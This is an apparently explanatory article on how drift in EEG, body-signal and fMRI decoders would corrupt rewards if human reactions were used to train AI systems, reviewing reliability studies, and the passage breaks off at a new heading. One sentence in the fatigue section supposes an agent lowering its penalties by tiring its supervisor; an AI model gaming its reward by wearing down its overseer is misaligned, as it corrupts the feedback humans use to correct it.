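# Calibration drift in brain and body signals used to train AI

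## How a human reaction is decoded and turned into a training signal

A decoder is a program that uses a recorded brain or body signal to estimate what a person intends, feels or judges. Engineers fit it to one person using recordings for which they already know the right answer. Later, the person's attention may fade over an hour, or the electrode cap may sit slightly further back the next morning, so the same judgement produces a different signal. Calibration drift is the growing mismatch between these changing signals and the decoder, which has not been updated.

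Calibration drift is an old problem in brain-computer interfaces, which let people operate a cursor, a speller or a robot through brain activity. It now matters for artificial intelligence because some researchers propose to train AI systems on human reactions read directly from the brain or body, alongside or instead of the ratings people now give with a click. If a reaction were misread, the error would become part of what the AI system learns to pursue.

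Ratings currently enter training mostly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate an AI system's outputs, and a second program, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. Training then adjusts the AI system to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. The reward model is needed because the system generates far more outputs during training than people could rate.

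### From an event to a number

*Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025) describes a complete chain from reaction to reward. A simulated robot arm has to pick up a red can and carry it to a goal past a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle and some bread. When someone watching notices the gripper swing too close to the bottle, for example, their brain produces an error-related potential (ErrP) within about half a second. An ErrP is a brief electrical response to noticing an error, whether one's own or a machine's. Thirty-two electrodes on the scalp record it using electroencephalography (EEG). Software reduces the signal to 256 samples a second, keeps only the frequencies between 1 and 20 cycles per second, and cuts out a two-second window aligned to the event, which leaves roughly 16,000 numbers. A small neural network uses these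 to estimate the probability p that the window contains an ErrP.

The decoded reward, the score that the learning system receives from the reaction, is 1 − p. If the decoder is 90% sure of an error, the reward is 0.1. Kim and colleagues combine this with ordinary task rewards, such as a penalty for collisions, and the learning algorithm changes the arm's behaviour to increase the total. The algorithm receives only this number from the person, so it can't distinguish a low reward caused by the arm's mistake from one caused by gel drying out under an electrode.

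The team replayed EEG from an existing dataset, recorded while 12 people watched a real robot make mistakes. No one watched this arm, so the experiment included no human reactions to anything new it did. Other groups have trained robots on error-related potentials (ErrPs) from live observers.

Decoders make mistakes on the first day too. Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán (2014), in *Errare machinale est*, a review of a decade of ErrP work, report accuracies of about 80% for single events. Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy (2026), in *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration*, found average accuracies between 54% and 87.2% across 13 articles. Accuracy alone doesn't show how many of the flagged errors are real, which matters for a reward, so it helps to split it into the hit rate, the share of real errors that the decoder flags, and the false-alarm rate, the share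 of correct actions that it wrongly flags. Suppose a robot errs in 25 of 100 moves, and the decoder has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. It flags 20 real errors and 15 correct moves, so even before any drift, more than two in five of its flags are false.

### What the sensors pick up

EEG measures the summed electrical activity of large populations of neurons. It is cheap and portable, and it tracks brain activity on a scale of milliseconds but locates it poorly. The error-related potential (ErrP) is among its better-understood signals. Chavarriaga and colleagues describe the ErrP that occurs when a brain-controlled cursor moves the wrong way. The difference between the responses to wrong and right moves has a small positive peak at about 200 milliseconds, a larger negative peak at about 250 and a still larger positive peak at about 320.

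Skin conductance rises when sweat glands in the palms and soles become active. It has a slowly changing level, overlaid with brief responses that typically come 1 to 5 seconds after an event, according to Masi, Amprimo and colleagues (2025) in *Short-Term Detection of Dynamic Stress Levels in Exergaming with Wearables*. The signal tracks arousal but is poor at separating pleasant arousal from unpleasant, as *Psychophysiological research in real-world environments* notes. A reward based on skin conductance could therefore give delight and disgust the same score.

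The optical sensor in a wristband can easily measure heart rate by detecting each pulse of blood under the skin. The variation in the intervals between beats tends to fall under stress. Exercise and breathing also change both measures, so a decoder has to distinguish their effects from those of a reaction.

A camera can record facial expressions without touching anyone. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) used recordings of 498 people to predict, from their faces, the keypress feedback they were giving to a learning agent. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020) did not use keypresses and instead mapped facial reactions directly to statistics about the task. But people can hide or fake expressions, and *GLSTNet*, a paper on recognising emotion from EEG, lists habit and culture as other influences on them.

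Most brain imaging measures changes in blood rather than electrical activity. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) covers the whole brain, including deep regions involved in reward, but the person must lie still in a scanner and the signal is slow. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines light through the skull and works in a wearable device, but it reaches only the outer part of the brain, and its signal peaks about 5 to 6 seconds after a brief event.

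Implanted electrodes give the sharpest signal in space and time. Surgeons can place them on the surface of the brain, a technique called electrocorticography, but because this requires an operation, it is limited to medical use for now.

### Why anyone would replace a rating

Kim and colleagues object that button presses and preference labels interrupt the interaction and give the user extra work. An error-related potential (ErrP) occurs automatically while the person watches, and the user doesn't have to learn how to produce it. Idesis, Kassinopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization*, add that such signals form a continuous stream and that recording them does not disturb the state under study, whereas a questionnaire might.

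Collecting feedback without asking people for extra effort may not require brain signals. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) found that implicit feedback, especially mouse movement, made reward models considerably better at predicting which answer a person preferred.

Involuntary feedback is also a little less reliable than the word suggests. Chavarriaga and colleagues point out that the ErrP varies with attention and engagement in the task, so an observer who stops caring gives weaker feedback without deciding to. Brain responses also need a decoder to interpret them, and someone has to sit through the trials used to fit it, whereas a button marked "bad" needs no fitting and means the same thing the next day. Kim and colleagues avoid the individual fitting session by training their decoder on other people's EEG, but for some participants it performs only marginally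 better than chance.

### Reinforcement learning from human brain

A proposal from January 2026 would bring these signals into the training of large general-purpose models. Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, calls it "reinforcement learning from human brain". Annotators would rate a model's outputs as they do now, but while wearing an EEG headset or lying in an fMRI scanner. Training would then seek outputs that score highly, on average, on

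r(x, y) + α B(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the model's output, and r is the usual reward model's score, learned from ratings. The last term is also standard. It penalises the model π for differing too much from a reference version π₀, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The new part is B, a number derived from brain activity related to valuation, and α sets its weight. B could come from a measurement or from a second model that has learned to predict the brain's response. Training would need this second model for the many outputs that no annotator sees.

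Donoso argues that a rating captures only part of the process that produced it. Two annotators may both click "better", one immediately and the other after a struggle. Brain signals of confidence could be used to give the first rating more weight, while markers of effort or self-control could show that the second comparison was difficult or ambiguous. Signals of novelty could direct evaluators to outputs worth a closer look, and signs of negative feeling could count against an output. Eye tracking might link a reaction to a particular passage. Donoso expects EEG to add little to the cost of a rating session.

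Donoso, who works for a neurotechnology company in Lausanne, presents this as a theoretical proposal, does not try to show that the algorithm works, and intends the brain signal to complement ratings. Donoso acknowledges that brain data are noisy and differ from person to person, but argues that training can rely on group statistics, which tolerate more noise than a device serving a single user. This works for errors that vary randomly between annotators, but less well for changes they share, such as tiredness at the end of a long session, because averaging does not remove a common shift. Donoso also assumes that B has already been preprocessed and normalised into a meaningful number, and much of the difficulty lies in producing that number.

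Donoso cites *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) as possible first evidence. Ten people each judged 130 AI-generated images as satisfying or not while wearing a 64-electrode cap. The team threw out trials in which a second judgement contradicted the first, and used a stretch of EEG that ended 0.3 seconds before the button press to keep the movement out of the data. The best decoder was right 80.68% of the time. When it detected dissatisfaction, the system rewrote the prompt and generated another image. The image model never changed, so this is steering rather than training. The recordings came from sessions of about an hour and a half, so the study does not show how well the same decoder would work a week later.

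### Two meanings of calibration

In this field, calibration means fitting a decoder to one person's signals, using moments when the right answer, called the ground-truth label, is known. Zhang and colleagues got these labels by asking participants. ErrP researchers more often stage the errors. In most of the experiments that Achanccaray and colleagues reviewed, the experimenters deliberately made the robot err in 20 to 35% of trials, so they knew which responses followed a mistake. Recalibration means refitting the decoder after its performance has slipped.

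Machine-learning researchers also use "calibration" to mean how well predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. A forecaster is well calibrated in this sense if it rains on 70% of the days for which the forecast gives a 70% chance of rain. A decoder freshly fitted to a person can still be poorly calibrated in this sense if, for example, it reports a 90% probability of error for moves of which only 60% were errors. From here on, calibration means fitting a decoder to a person.

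### How a signal drifts

Calibration drift comes from nonstationarity, which is change over time in a signal's statistical properties, such as its average or spread. This change can make a decoder less accurate in different ways. For example, a decoder might use a single number, the size of a person's response after each move of a robot. If correct moves give readings around 2 and errors around 8 on the day the decoder is fitted, engineers might set it to flag any reading above 5 as an error.

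An offset shift moves the signal's baseline without changing its response to events. If every reading rises by 4, correct moves go from 2 to 6 and errors go from 8 to 12. The gap is still 6, but the decoder now flags every move as an error because both readings are above its cut-off. The slow component of skin conductance drifts in much the same way. A system with a fixed cut-off is vulnerable to this drift. Zhang and colleagues' system, for example, accepts an image whenever the decoded probability of satisfaction reaches 0.5, and it uses that cut-off for every user.

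A gain change makes the same evaluation produce a stronger or weaker response. Correct moves still give a reading of 2, but an error now adds 2 instead of 6. Errors therefore give a reading of 4, which is below the cut-off, and the decoder misses them. Chavarriaga and colleagues describe a case relevant to AI training, in which people tend to show smaller ErrPs when they only monitor a device than when they control it. A decoder fitted while someone controls a device could therefore miss errors once that person only monitors it.

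A mapping change alters the link between a signal pattern and the person's evaluation. Suppose that on the day of fitting, nine in ten readings above 5 followed errors. A month later, high readings are just as common and just as high, but only five in ten follow errors. The others follow moves that the person found surprising and rather good. This is plausible because one leading account ties the ErrP to outcomes that differ from what the person expected. The same evaluation can also start to produce a new pattern. In an experiment with six people, which Chavarriaga and colleagues review, ErrPs in three tasks had much the same shape and size but peaked at different times. After such a shift, a decoder that measures the dip at a fixed moment would measure too early or too late.

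Cecotti, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Stationarity in Brain-Computer Interfaces*, attribute many failures of EEG decoders to covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. The examples above do not strictly fit this definition, because the relation changed as well. A reading of 6 pointed to an error before the offset shift but to a correct move after it. It is more practical to distinguish these changes by what is needed to repair them. After an offset shift or a gain change, a higher reading still means a likelier error, so shifting or rescaling the readings can correct them. After the month in which good surprises began to look like errors, rescaling does not help, and only fresh ground-truth labels would reveal the problem.

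Cecotti and colleagues sort the changes by scale. Within a session, one continuous sitting with the sensors on, the causes include fatigue, wavering attention and mood. Between sessions, the electrodes shift, their contact with the skin varies, and the person may have slept better or worse or become more practised at the task. Between people, the differences are partly anatomical, including the thickness of the skull and the folding of the cortex. Each form of drift can occur at more than one scale. A small shift in an electrode can both weaken a response and change its pattern across the scalp, and if the person is also tired that day, the decoder receives the combined effects in the same 16,000 numbers.

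## Brain recordings compared across days and across people

Researchers measure how much brain signals change by recording the same people again. Psychologists usually summarise the comparison as test-retest reliability, which is how far a measurement ranks people the same way on both occasions. Engineers fit a decoder to the first recording and count its mistakes on the second. These results can disagree, since a decoder can fail on a signal with high test-retest reliability or work well on one with low reliability.

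### The intraclass correlation

The standard figure for test-retest reliability is the intraclass correlation (ICC), which normally runs from 0 to 1. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, define it as

ICC = variance between people / (variance between people + variance between sessions + error variance)

Variance between sessions comes from changes the whole group shares, such as everyone responding more weakly the second time. Error variance comes from changes that differ from person to person, such as responses that get stronger in some people and weaker in others.

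Suppose a laboratory measures the size of people's brain responses to mistakes on two days. The variance between people is 6, the variance between sessions is 1 and the error variance is 3, so the ICC is 6/10, or 0.6. The laboratory then tests a more uniform group. The variance between people is now 1 and the other two variances are unchanged, so the ICC drops to 1/5, or 0.2. The measurement is as precise as before, but these people are too alike for it to rank them well.

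The ICC also indicates how well a measurement of one person predicts their measurement on another day. Suppose the group averages 6 microvolts and one member had a response of 10 on Monday. Leaving aside any change that the whole group shares, the best guess for that person's next recording is the group average plus the ICC times the person's distance from it. The guess is 6 + 0.6 × 4, or 8.4 microvolts, with an ICC of 0.6, and 6.8 with an ICC of 0.2. In the second case, engineers who scale a decoder to the person's Monday response are adjusting it mostly for variation specific to that day.

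Researchers use several versions of the ICC, and some of them miss drift that would ruin a decoder. The formula above gives a lower value when everyone's readings shift together, but ICC(3,1), a version common in brain imaging, ignores such shifts. If everyone's readings rose by 4, as in the offset shift that made a decoder flag every correct move, ICC(3,1) could remain a perfect 1. A gain change does lower it. *Impact of analytic decisions on test–retest reliability of individual and group estimates* (Demidenko, Mumford and Poldrack, 2024) gives the example of five people who score 1, 3, 6, 9 and 12 on one occasion and three times as much on the next. The ordinary correlation between the two sets of scores is 1, while ICC(3,1) is 0.60.

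### Brain responses to errors

Most of the retest data on error responses come from tasks in which people press buttons quickly and sometimes press the wrong one. Within about a tenth of a second of a wrong press, electrodes over the front and middle of the head record a negative dip called the error-related negativity (ERN). Correct presses produce a smaller dip or none. The review *Stability, change, and reliable individual differences in electroencephalography measures* lists ICCs for several groups of adults. The values below are for the ERN's peak and for the difference between the responses to errors and to correct presses.

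| People | Time between recordings | ICC of the ERN | ICC of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 2 weeks | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| 14 | 28 days | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| 25 | 1 month | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| 33 | 5 months | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| 26 | 1.5 to 2.5 years | 0.62 | 0.60 |

The ERN is fairly reliable, even over two years. A decoder depends more on the difference, because it has to tell errors from correct actions, and the difference was less reliable in four of the five groups (though only barely in the last). In the group of 33, the ICC of the difference ranged from 0.15 to 0.47, depending on which electrodes researchers used and how they defined the size of the dip. Reliability wasn't clearly lower over longer intervals, but the groups also differed in age, task and equipment, so the comparison is weak.

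The timing of the response is less reliable than its size. Across 83 measurements of various brain responses in adults, the average ICC for peak time in the review was 0.48. For the ERN, values in these and similar groups are mostly between about 0.3 and 0.6. This could be a problem for a decoder that looks for the dip at a fixed time. Some of the variation may come from laboratory equipment, since presenting a stimulus slightly early or late shifts the apparent time of the response.

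Within a single sitting, the ERN is more consistent. *A network analysis of affective and motivational individual differences and error monitoring* gives an average internal consistency of 0.87 for 236 people, meaning that different sets of trials from the same sitting give similar estimates of a person's average response. The lower retest values therefore suggest that something changes between days. But averaging also helps considerably, since the mean ERN was about 3.7 microvolts deep, while the spread from trial to trial within a person averaged about 8.3 microvolts. Psychologists can reduce the effect of that spread by averaging over many errors, but a decoder that gives a robot a reward after each move has to rely on a single response.

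There is a further gap between these tasks and AI training: the participants made the mistakes themselves instead of watching a machine make them.

### Reward responses in the scanner

The valuation signal that Donoso proposes could come from an fMRI scanner, and the retest results for this kind of recording are worse. *What Is the Test-Retest Reliability of Common Task-Functional MRI Measures?* (Elliott, Knodt and colleagues, 2020) pooled published ICCs for brain activity during tasks involving emotion, reward, memory and other functions. The average was 0.397 in the 77 experiments where researchers reported every ICC they calculated, and 0.705 in 13 others where they reported only values above some minimum. Combining the two groups therefore makes the recordings look more reliable than they are.

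Elliott and colleagues then analysed newer scans from modern machines. Forty-five people had done seven tasks twice, about 140 days apart on average, and another 20 had done four tasks twice, about 79 days apart. Every task strongly activated its target region in the group as a whole, but the ICCs for those regions ranged from 0.067 to 0.485. The scanners measured the average thickness of the same people's cortex with ICCs of about 0.94 and 0.95, so a simple scanner fault doesn't explain the low values.

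Better analysis improves reliability only to a limited extent. Demidenko and colleagues took a task in which a cue announces that a fast button press will win money, and analysed the data in 240 ways in three samples of 60, 81 and 119 people. The best median ICC was only 0.43 to 0.55, depending on the sample. One of the most helpful changes was to compare activity after the winning cue with activity during unmodelled stretches of the task, rather than after a neutral cue. This makes the measure more reliable but harder to interpret, because part of it may reflect seeing a cue of any kind. For a system that needs to know how much someone values an outcome, that ambiguity outweighs the gain in reliability.

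*fMRI can be highly reliable, but it depends on what you measure*, a reply to Elliott and colleagues, attributes low reliability to small samples and to averaging activity over one region. It cites ICCs above 0.75 for measures that combine activity across many parts of the brain, in eight studies of pain and a study of more than 300 people viewing emotional images. These are short-term values, and pain is a strong stimulus. Still, a decoder would normally use such a combined pattern, so these results are probably more relevant to engineers than the single-region average. The reply also points out that some uses of brain imaging don't need reliable differences between people.

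### Why a robust effect can rank people poorly

A task can activate a brain region in nearly every group and still give unstable scores for individuals. Hedge and colleagues explain this with classic psychology experiments that students repeated after three weeks. In one of them, participants indicated which way an arrow pointed while the arrows above and below it pointed the same way or the opposite way. Psychologists have found many times that opposite arrows slow people down.

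In the first group of 47 students, response times had ICCs of 0.74 with matching arrows and 0.66 with opposite ones. The slowdown, which is the difference between the two times, had an ICC of only 0.40, even though its typical error was smaller, at 15 milliseconds against 24 for the times with matching arrows. If we ignore shifts that the whole group shared, the ICC formula implies that the standard deviation between students was about 40 milliseconds for times with matching arrows and only about 12 for the slowdown. Someone who is slow in one condition is usually slow in the other, so the subtraction removes most of what distinguishes one person from another, along with some of the error.

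Experimenters want a small spread between people because a standard test for a group effect divides the average effect by a measure of that spread, so a smaller spread makes the effect easier to detect. But the intraclass correlation (ICC) has the spread between people in its numerator, so a small spread lowers it. Hedge and colleagues report an extreme case from a task that used large letters made of small ones. People responded faster to the large letter, and this effect was highly robust, but the ICC for the size of the effect was 0.

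A low ICC in the fMRI results can come from changes within people or from small differences between them. Only the first is a problem for a decoder that detects errors, so the two causes have to be distinguished. Such a decoder doesn't need to rank people. It would work best if everyone produced an identical response every day, which would leave no differences between people to rank and no meaningful ICC.

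*Precision Imaging for Intraindividual Investigation of the Reward Response* (Mattoni, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports 44 usable scanning sessions from four people, typically three or four days apart. In the first task, participants tried to win money with fast button presses. In the second, they guessed the values of cards for gains and losses. Retest ICCs ranged from 0.07 to 0.15 for the first task and from near 0 to 0.36 for the second. Responses were moderately consistent within a run of trials. Between random halves of the same run, activity in the ventral striatum, a deep brain region involved in reward, had a reliability of 0.61 in the first task and 0.48 in the second. The scans were evidently measuring something that changed between visits.

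Some of the change was in how the participants felt. Their ratings of mood and alertness accounted for 8% to 20% of the variation within a person, averaged over the four people and depending on the task and measure, and for 31% in one case. Halfway through each session, the team tried to cheer the participants up with soothing music and one of their own happy memories. Mood rose by about 10 points on a 100-point scale. The response to the prospect of winning then rose slightly in most individual comparisons, but not significantly across the sample.

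Four people are too few to estimate the variance between people well, so the ICC is not trustworthy. The changes within each person are better supported because they were measured over up to a dozen sessions. If Donoso's brain signal behaved the same way, a model's answer could receive a higher reward simply because the annotator was in a good mood that evening.

### Decoders on a new day

*Inter- and Intra-Subject Variability in EEG* (Tran, Vo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 studies, describes a direct measure of how much accuracy a decoder loses to drift. Engineers subtract the decoder's accuracy on other data from its accuracy on the session or person they fitted it to. Accuracy typically falls when the same person returns for another session, and falls further on a different person. The largest losses occur on data from another laboratory, where the equipment and procedures also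 differ.

A dataset by Ma and colleagues, which Tran and colleagues include, indicates how much accuracy decoders lose between days. Twenty-five people imagined making movements on five days, each two or three days apart. The decoders were right 68.8% of the time within a session but only 53.7% across sessions, not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two options. This loss of 15 percentage points appeared within days. After the decoders adapted to the new session, their accuracy was 78.9%, higher than the original figure, probably because they could also learn from earlier days. The new signal therefore still contained the information, but in a form the old decoders could not use well.

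Some published accuracies are too high to begin with. EEG segments from the same sitting share that day's peculiarities, such as a loose electrode. If engineers shuffle the trials and use some to fit the decoder and the rest to test it, the decoder can learn those peculiarities and use them in the test. Tran and colleagues warn that careless splits of this kind inflate accuracy, and they also make the later drop look steeper.

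*Person-identifying brainprints are stably embedded in EEG mindprints* describes a program that was trained on one day's EEG to recognise which of ten people a recording came from, then tested on recordings from up to four weeks later. Accuracy stayed above the 10% expected by chance but declined as the gap between the training and test days grew. The gradual decline suggests that something in the people, or in the way they did the task, was slowly changing. Putting the electrode cap back in a slightly different place would also lower accuracy, but that alone should cause a single drop at the first new session, after which accuracy would stay level.

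Error-related potentials (ErrPs) seem to survive a change of day better than imagined movement does. In *Learning from EEG Error-related Potentials in Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Chavarriaga and Millán (2010) recorded people while they monitored an external agent, a task close to supervising an AI system. The responses remained very similar between sessions, even when the recordings were about two years apart. In earlier work from Millán's group, decoders that used recordings up to three months old recognised 79.2% of errors and 83.5% of correct trials, which is about as accurate as many ErrP decoders are on the day they are fitted. Based on such results, Iwane, Chavarriaga and colleagues described ErrPs in 2016 as rather stable across sessions.

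*Detection of Error-Related Potentials in Stroke Patients from EEG* tested a neural network on people who had had a stroke. Accuracy reached around 90% when the network was fitted and tested on the same day. It was significantly lower, though still above chance, when the fitting data came from a different day. First-day accuracy was a poor guide to a person's accuracy on the second day, so researchers couldn't have used the first visit to screen for suitable participants. A simple linear decoder did worse than the neural network within a day but may have carried over better to new days and new people. A flexible network can learn more of the patterns specific to one recording, which stop being useful when those patterns change.

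These findings are compatible because a brain response can be stable even when a decoder trained on it is not. Averaged over many trials, an ErrP can keep its overall shape for years, but a decoder trained on thousands of numbers from one afternoon also picks up details that are gone a week later. The timing of an ErrP is also known from the event that triggers it, whereas people who imagine a movement choose when and how to do it, and may change both with practice. This difference is a plausible reason for the advantage of ErrPs, but none of these studies tested it by running both kinds of decoder on the same people over the same weeks.

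### Decoders on a new person

Differences between people are usually larger than changes within one person, according to Tran and colleagues. They cite an experiment by Melnik and colleagues that compared sources of variation in EEG. The participant accounted for 32% of the variance, the recording system for 9% and the session for 1%. These percentages are rough because the experiment had only four participants. A new session could still impair a decoder, because the signal that separates an error from a correct move may itself be a very small part of the total variance. Cecotti and colleagues note that the differences between two people's brain activity often exceed the differences between the mental states that a decoder is supposed to distinguish.

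Engineers would still like a generic decoder, one that works on people whose recordings it wasn't trained on. ErrPs are a good candidate because their general shape is similar from person to person. *A generic error-related potential classifier based on simulated subjects* presents a decoder trained on simulated EEG, built from published descriptions of the ErrP, together with real recordings from a simple snake game. It worked on several datasets without further training, but less well than decoders fitted to each person. Its performance also varied a great deal between people, as did that of Kim and colleagues' decoder.

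This unevenness would matter more in AI training than the average does. If an AI system learned from ten people's reactions through one generic decoder, the reward would mainly reflect the people whose responses resembled the decoder's training data. The others would contribute mostly noise, and averaging over the group would hide the problem.

A method that works for a new person may still fail on a new day. Tran and colleagues review experiments with imagined movement in which Huang and colleagues found that signals vary between people in different ways than they vary between one person's sessions. The experiments had only ten participants, but the result is consistent with the two kinds of variation having partly different causes.

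### What changes in a scalp recording

The most mundane cause is the position of the electrodes. Tran and colleagues cite measurements by Scrivener and Reader in which electrode placement varied between people by about 4 to 7 millimetres, depending on the direction. An electrode that has moved picks up a different mixture of sources in the brain. Drying gel, sweat and a tighter or looser cap also change the electrical resistance between electrode and skin, which adds noise and distorts the size of the signal. EEG always measures a voltage between two points, and laboratories use different reference points, which can change the pattern across the scalp.

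Sleep and alertness change brain activity itself. In tired people, slow EEG rhythms tend to grow stronger and the responses to events weaker, so a bad night's sleep can cause a gain change for an error decoder. Stress, hydration, hormones and the time of day also have effects. Researchers can limit some of these effects by controlling the recording conditions. Wang and colleagues recorded 60 young adults at rest three times within about a month, and the alpha rhythm (roughly 8 to 12 cycles a second) had an ICC above 0.8. Tran and colleagues list control of the participants' state as critical to that result. The state of an annotator wearing a headset at home would be harder to control.

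Learning changes a person's brain signals. Cecotti and colleagues describe how imagined movement at first activates broad areas of the cortex and then, with practice, more limited ones. As the person gets better at the task, a decoder fitted to their earlier signals becomes outdated. People who supervise an AI system may likewise learn what to expect from it and find different things surprising, which could lead to a mapping change.

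Anatomy explains much of the difference between people's brain recordings, but almost none of the change in one person's recordings from one day to the next. Simulations show that identical activity in two brains can produce quite different voltages on the scalp, partly because tissues vary in how well they conduct electricity. Age and illness also contribute to the differences between people, partly by changing how the brain responds.

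Experiments that compare two days rarely show which of these causes was at work, because a second visit changes most of them together. The researcher puts the cap on again, and the participant has slept, eaten and had some practice. *Unobtrusive ambulatory EEG using a smartphone and flexible printed electrodes* comes close to separating them. Ten people wore electrodes around their ears and left them on between a morning and an afternoon recording. A decoder fitted to the morning's responses to target stimuli was right 70.3% of the time in the morning and 70.9% in the afternoon, so several hours did not measurably reduce accuracy while the electrodes stayed in place. Changes in electrode placement may therefore explain some of the loss between days, but so may a night's sleep, which the participants also didn't have between recordings. To isolate the effect of putting the cap on again, researchers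 could remove and replace it within the same hour, and compare the loss with that in people who keep it on overnight.

With only two sessions, researchers also can't tell a steady trend from ordinary variation between days. If accuracy is 10 points lower on the second day, the signal may be drifting further each day from the data the decoder was fitted to, or the second day may have been a bad one. A trend would call for regular refitting, whereas after a single bad day the old decoder might work again the next morning. In one of the largest datasets in the survey by Tran and colleagues, 95 of 106 people came back, each for only one more session.

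## Fatigue, habituation and expectation within one session

Brain and body signals also change while the sensors stay on. Experiments within one session can show more clearly how tiredness, repetition and expectation affect a decoder, because a night's sleep or a repositioned cap can't explain the changes. Some of these changes occur in the minutes between fitting a decoder and first using it.

### From the calibration recording to live use

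Shenoy, Krauledat and colleagues measured this early change in *Towards adaptive classification for BCI* (2006), using an interface that moves a cursor when a person imagines moving a hand or foot. During calibration, volunteers saw a cue about every five and a half seconds and imagined the movement it indicated. The team fitted a decoder to the two movements it could best tell apart, and the volunteers then used the decoder to steer a cursor into highlighted targets. The highlighted target showed which movement the person intended, so the team had ground-truth labels for live use as well as calibration. Six people took part in the Berlin study, three of them co-authors, and the method worked for five.

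The decoder condensed 128 channels of EEG into a few numbers and drew a straight boundary between the two movements. For each live recording, the team calculated how far this boundary would have to move to minimise errors. They expressed the distance as a fraction of the gap between the old boundary and the average calibration signal for a movement. A value of 1 would mean that the signals had shifted enough to put the average for one movement on the old boundary. The table gives the range over three live recordings per person.

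| Person | Shift needed | Estimated errors removed by the shift |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.06 to 0.09 | 0 to 5% |
| B | 0.01 to 0.12 | 0 to 11% |
| C | 0.26 to 0.60 | 3 to 18% |
| D | 0.56 to 0.83 | 20 to 33% |
| E | 0.80 to 0.94 | 21 to 26% |

The likely cause was a weakening of the alpha rhythm at the back of the head, which is strong when the visual cortex has little to process. The calibration screen offered little to look at, whereas the cursor game kept the eyes busy. The difference between the two imagined movements stayed much the same, so this is mainly an offset shift. Engineers can correct it by adding a constant to the decoder's output, just as subtracting 4 from every reading would have corrected the error detector whose baseline had risen by 4. A constant was not always enough, because in four of the 15 recordings, also refitting the angle of the boundary would have removed a further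 13 to 29% of the errors.

One minute of labelled live data was enough to estimate the constant, and this single correction did about as well as methods that kept updating the decoder. Building a new decoder from the live data alone didn't help, probably because there was too little of it. The correction held for up to an hour on average, although some people lost and regained control during that time. Shenoy and colleagues recommend a fresh calibration of two to three minutes every half hour, or a new correction whenever the signals visibly change. They tested the corrections on stored recordings, so nobody steered with a corrected decoder. The labelled minute is hard to get in AI training, because when a person reacts to a new answer, no highlighted target shows what they think of it.

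The error-related potential (ErrP) also changes between calibration and live use, but in a different way. In *Online detection of error-related potentials boosts the performance of mental typewriters*, people calibrated an ErrP decoder while choosing letters with a keyboard, then used it while choosing letters through brain signals. Abu-Alqumsan, Kapeller and colleagues point out in *Invariance and variability in interaction error-related potentials and their consequences for classification* that in live use the response was stronger and earlier, and the decoder worked less well. Adding a constant would not correct these differences, because the greater strength is a gain change and the earlier timing is a mapping change, in which the same judgement produces a different pattern.

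Abu-Alqumsan and colleagues also ran three tasks with 11 people and attribute much of the variation between tasks to the mental steps needed to recognise an error. Seeing a cursor go left instead of right takes one comparison, while finding a false statement in a paragraph takes reading, memory and some doubt. A decoder calibrated on cursor errors could therefore be badly matched to an annotator's reactions from the start of a session, before the annotator is tired.

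### Two hours without a break

In *Effects of mental fatigue on attention* (Boksem, Meijman and Lorist, 2005), people did a visual attention task for three hours without rest. Their theta and lower-alpha rhythms, both fairly slow, became stronger, and they reacted more slowly and made more mistakes. The review *Applications of EEG indices for the quantification of human cognitive performance* reports that other studies also find stronger alpha and theta rhythms with time on task, but that results for the faster beta rhythm conflict. Fatigue therefore causes an offset shift for a decoder that uses the strength of alpha and theta rhythms.

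The response to errors changes differently. In a follow-up published in 2006, the same three researchers recorded 19 people who responded to letters by lifting the left or right finger for two hours without a break. The participants had handed in their watches and didn't know how long the task would last. Over the two hours, their error-related negativity (ERN), the dip that follows one's own wrong response, shrank from 9.5 to 3.5 microvolts, but its timing stayed the same. Errors rose from 9.2% to 12.9% of responses, and the share of errors they corrected immediately fell from 73% to 39%.

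This gain change is nearly as large as the one in the earlier example, where the decoder missed the errors. In a system that turns decoded errors into penalties, an agent would receive a smaller penalty for the same mistake in the second hour than in the first, so an agent able to tire its supervisor could lower its penalties by doing so.

Drying electrode gel is an unlikely explanation, since it should have weakened other brain responses too. The P300, a positive wave that follows a noticed or awaited stimulus by roughly 300 milliseconds or more, kept its size in the same recordings. Motivation seems to have mattered more. After two hours, the researchers promised 25 euros to the best performers. The ERN grew again in the nine people who then became more accurate, but not in the ten who mainly became faster. This tentatively suggests that a tired person can still produce a strong ERN when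 accuracy matters to them, but the groups were small and the researchers formed them after seeing the results.

In another experiment from the same laboratory, with 24 women, the slow part of the ERN (1 to 4 cycles per second) shrank more than the faster part. Because the response changed shape as well as size, multiplying the whole signal by a constant would only partly restore it.

An hour of monotonous work may be enough to reduce the error-related negativity (ERN), a brain signal that follows a mistake. In *Sustained Attention is Associated with Error Processing Impairment*, Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2015) had one group of men spend an hour watching for numbers on a screen and pressing a key each time one appeared. This group and a rested group then sorted pictures with four keys. The ERN was smaller in the tired group, and people who reported more fatigue tended to have a smaller ERN,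 with correlations of about 0.5. But the study compared two separate groups rather than the same people before and after the hour of work, and the team had to drop 11 of the 41 participants, mostly because they made fewer than five errors.

Xiao and colleagues cite experiments by Clayson and colleagues and by Wiswede and colleagues as evidence that the ERN can stay unchanged under milder fatigue. In an earlier Groningen experiment with 15 women, the ERN fell mainly between the second and third half-hours of a two-hour task. The decline may therefore begin only after a certain amount of work, and a 40-minute laboratory session could miss it. In all these experiments people reacted to their own mistakes, so the results can't show how quickly the response fades in someone watching a robot, who has less to do and may lose interest sooner.

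### Fatigue in interfaces that depend on attention

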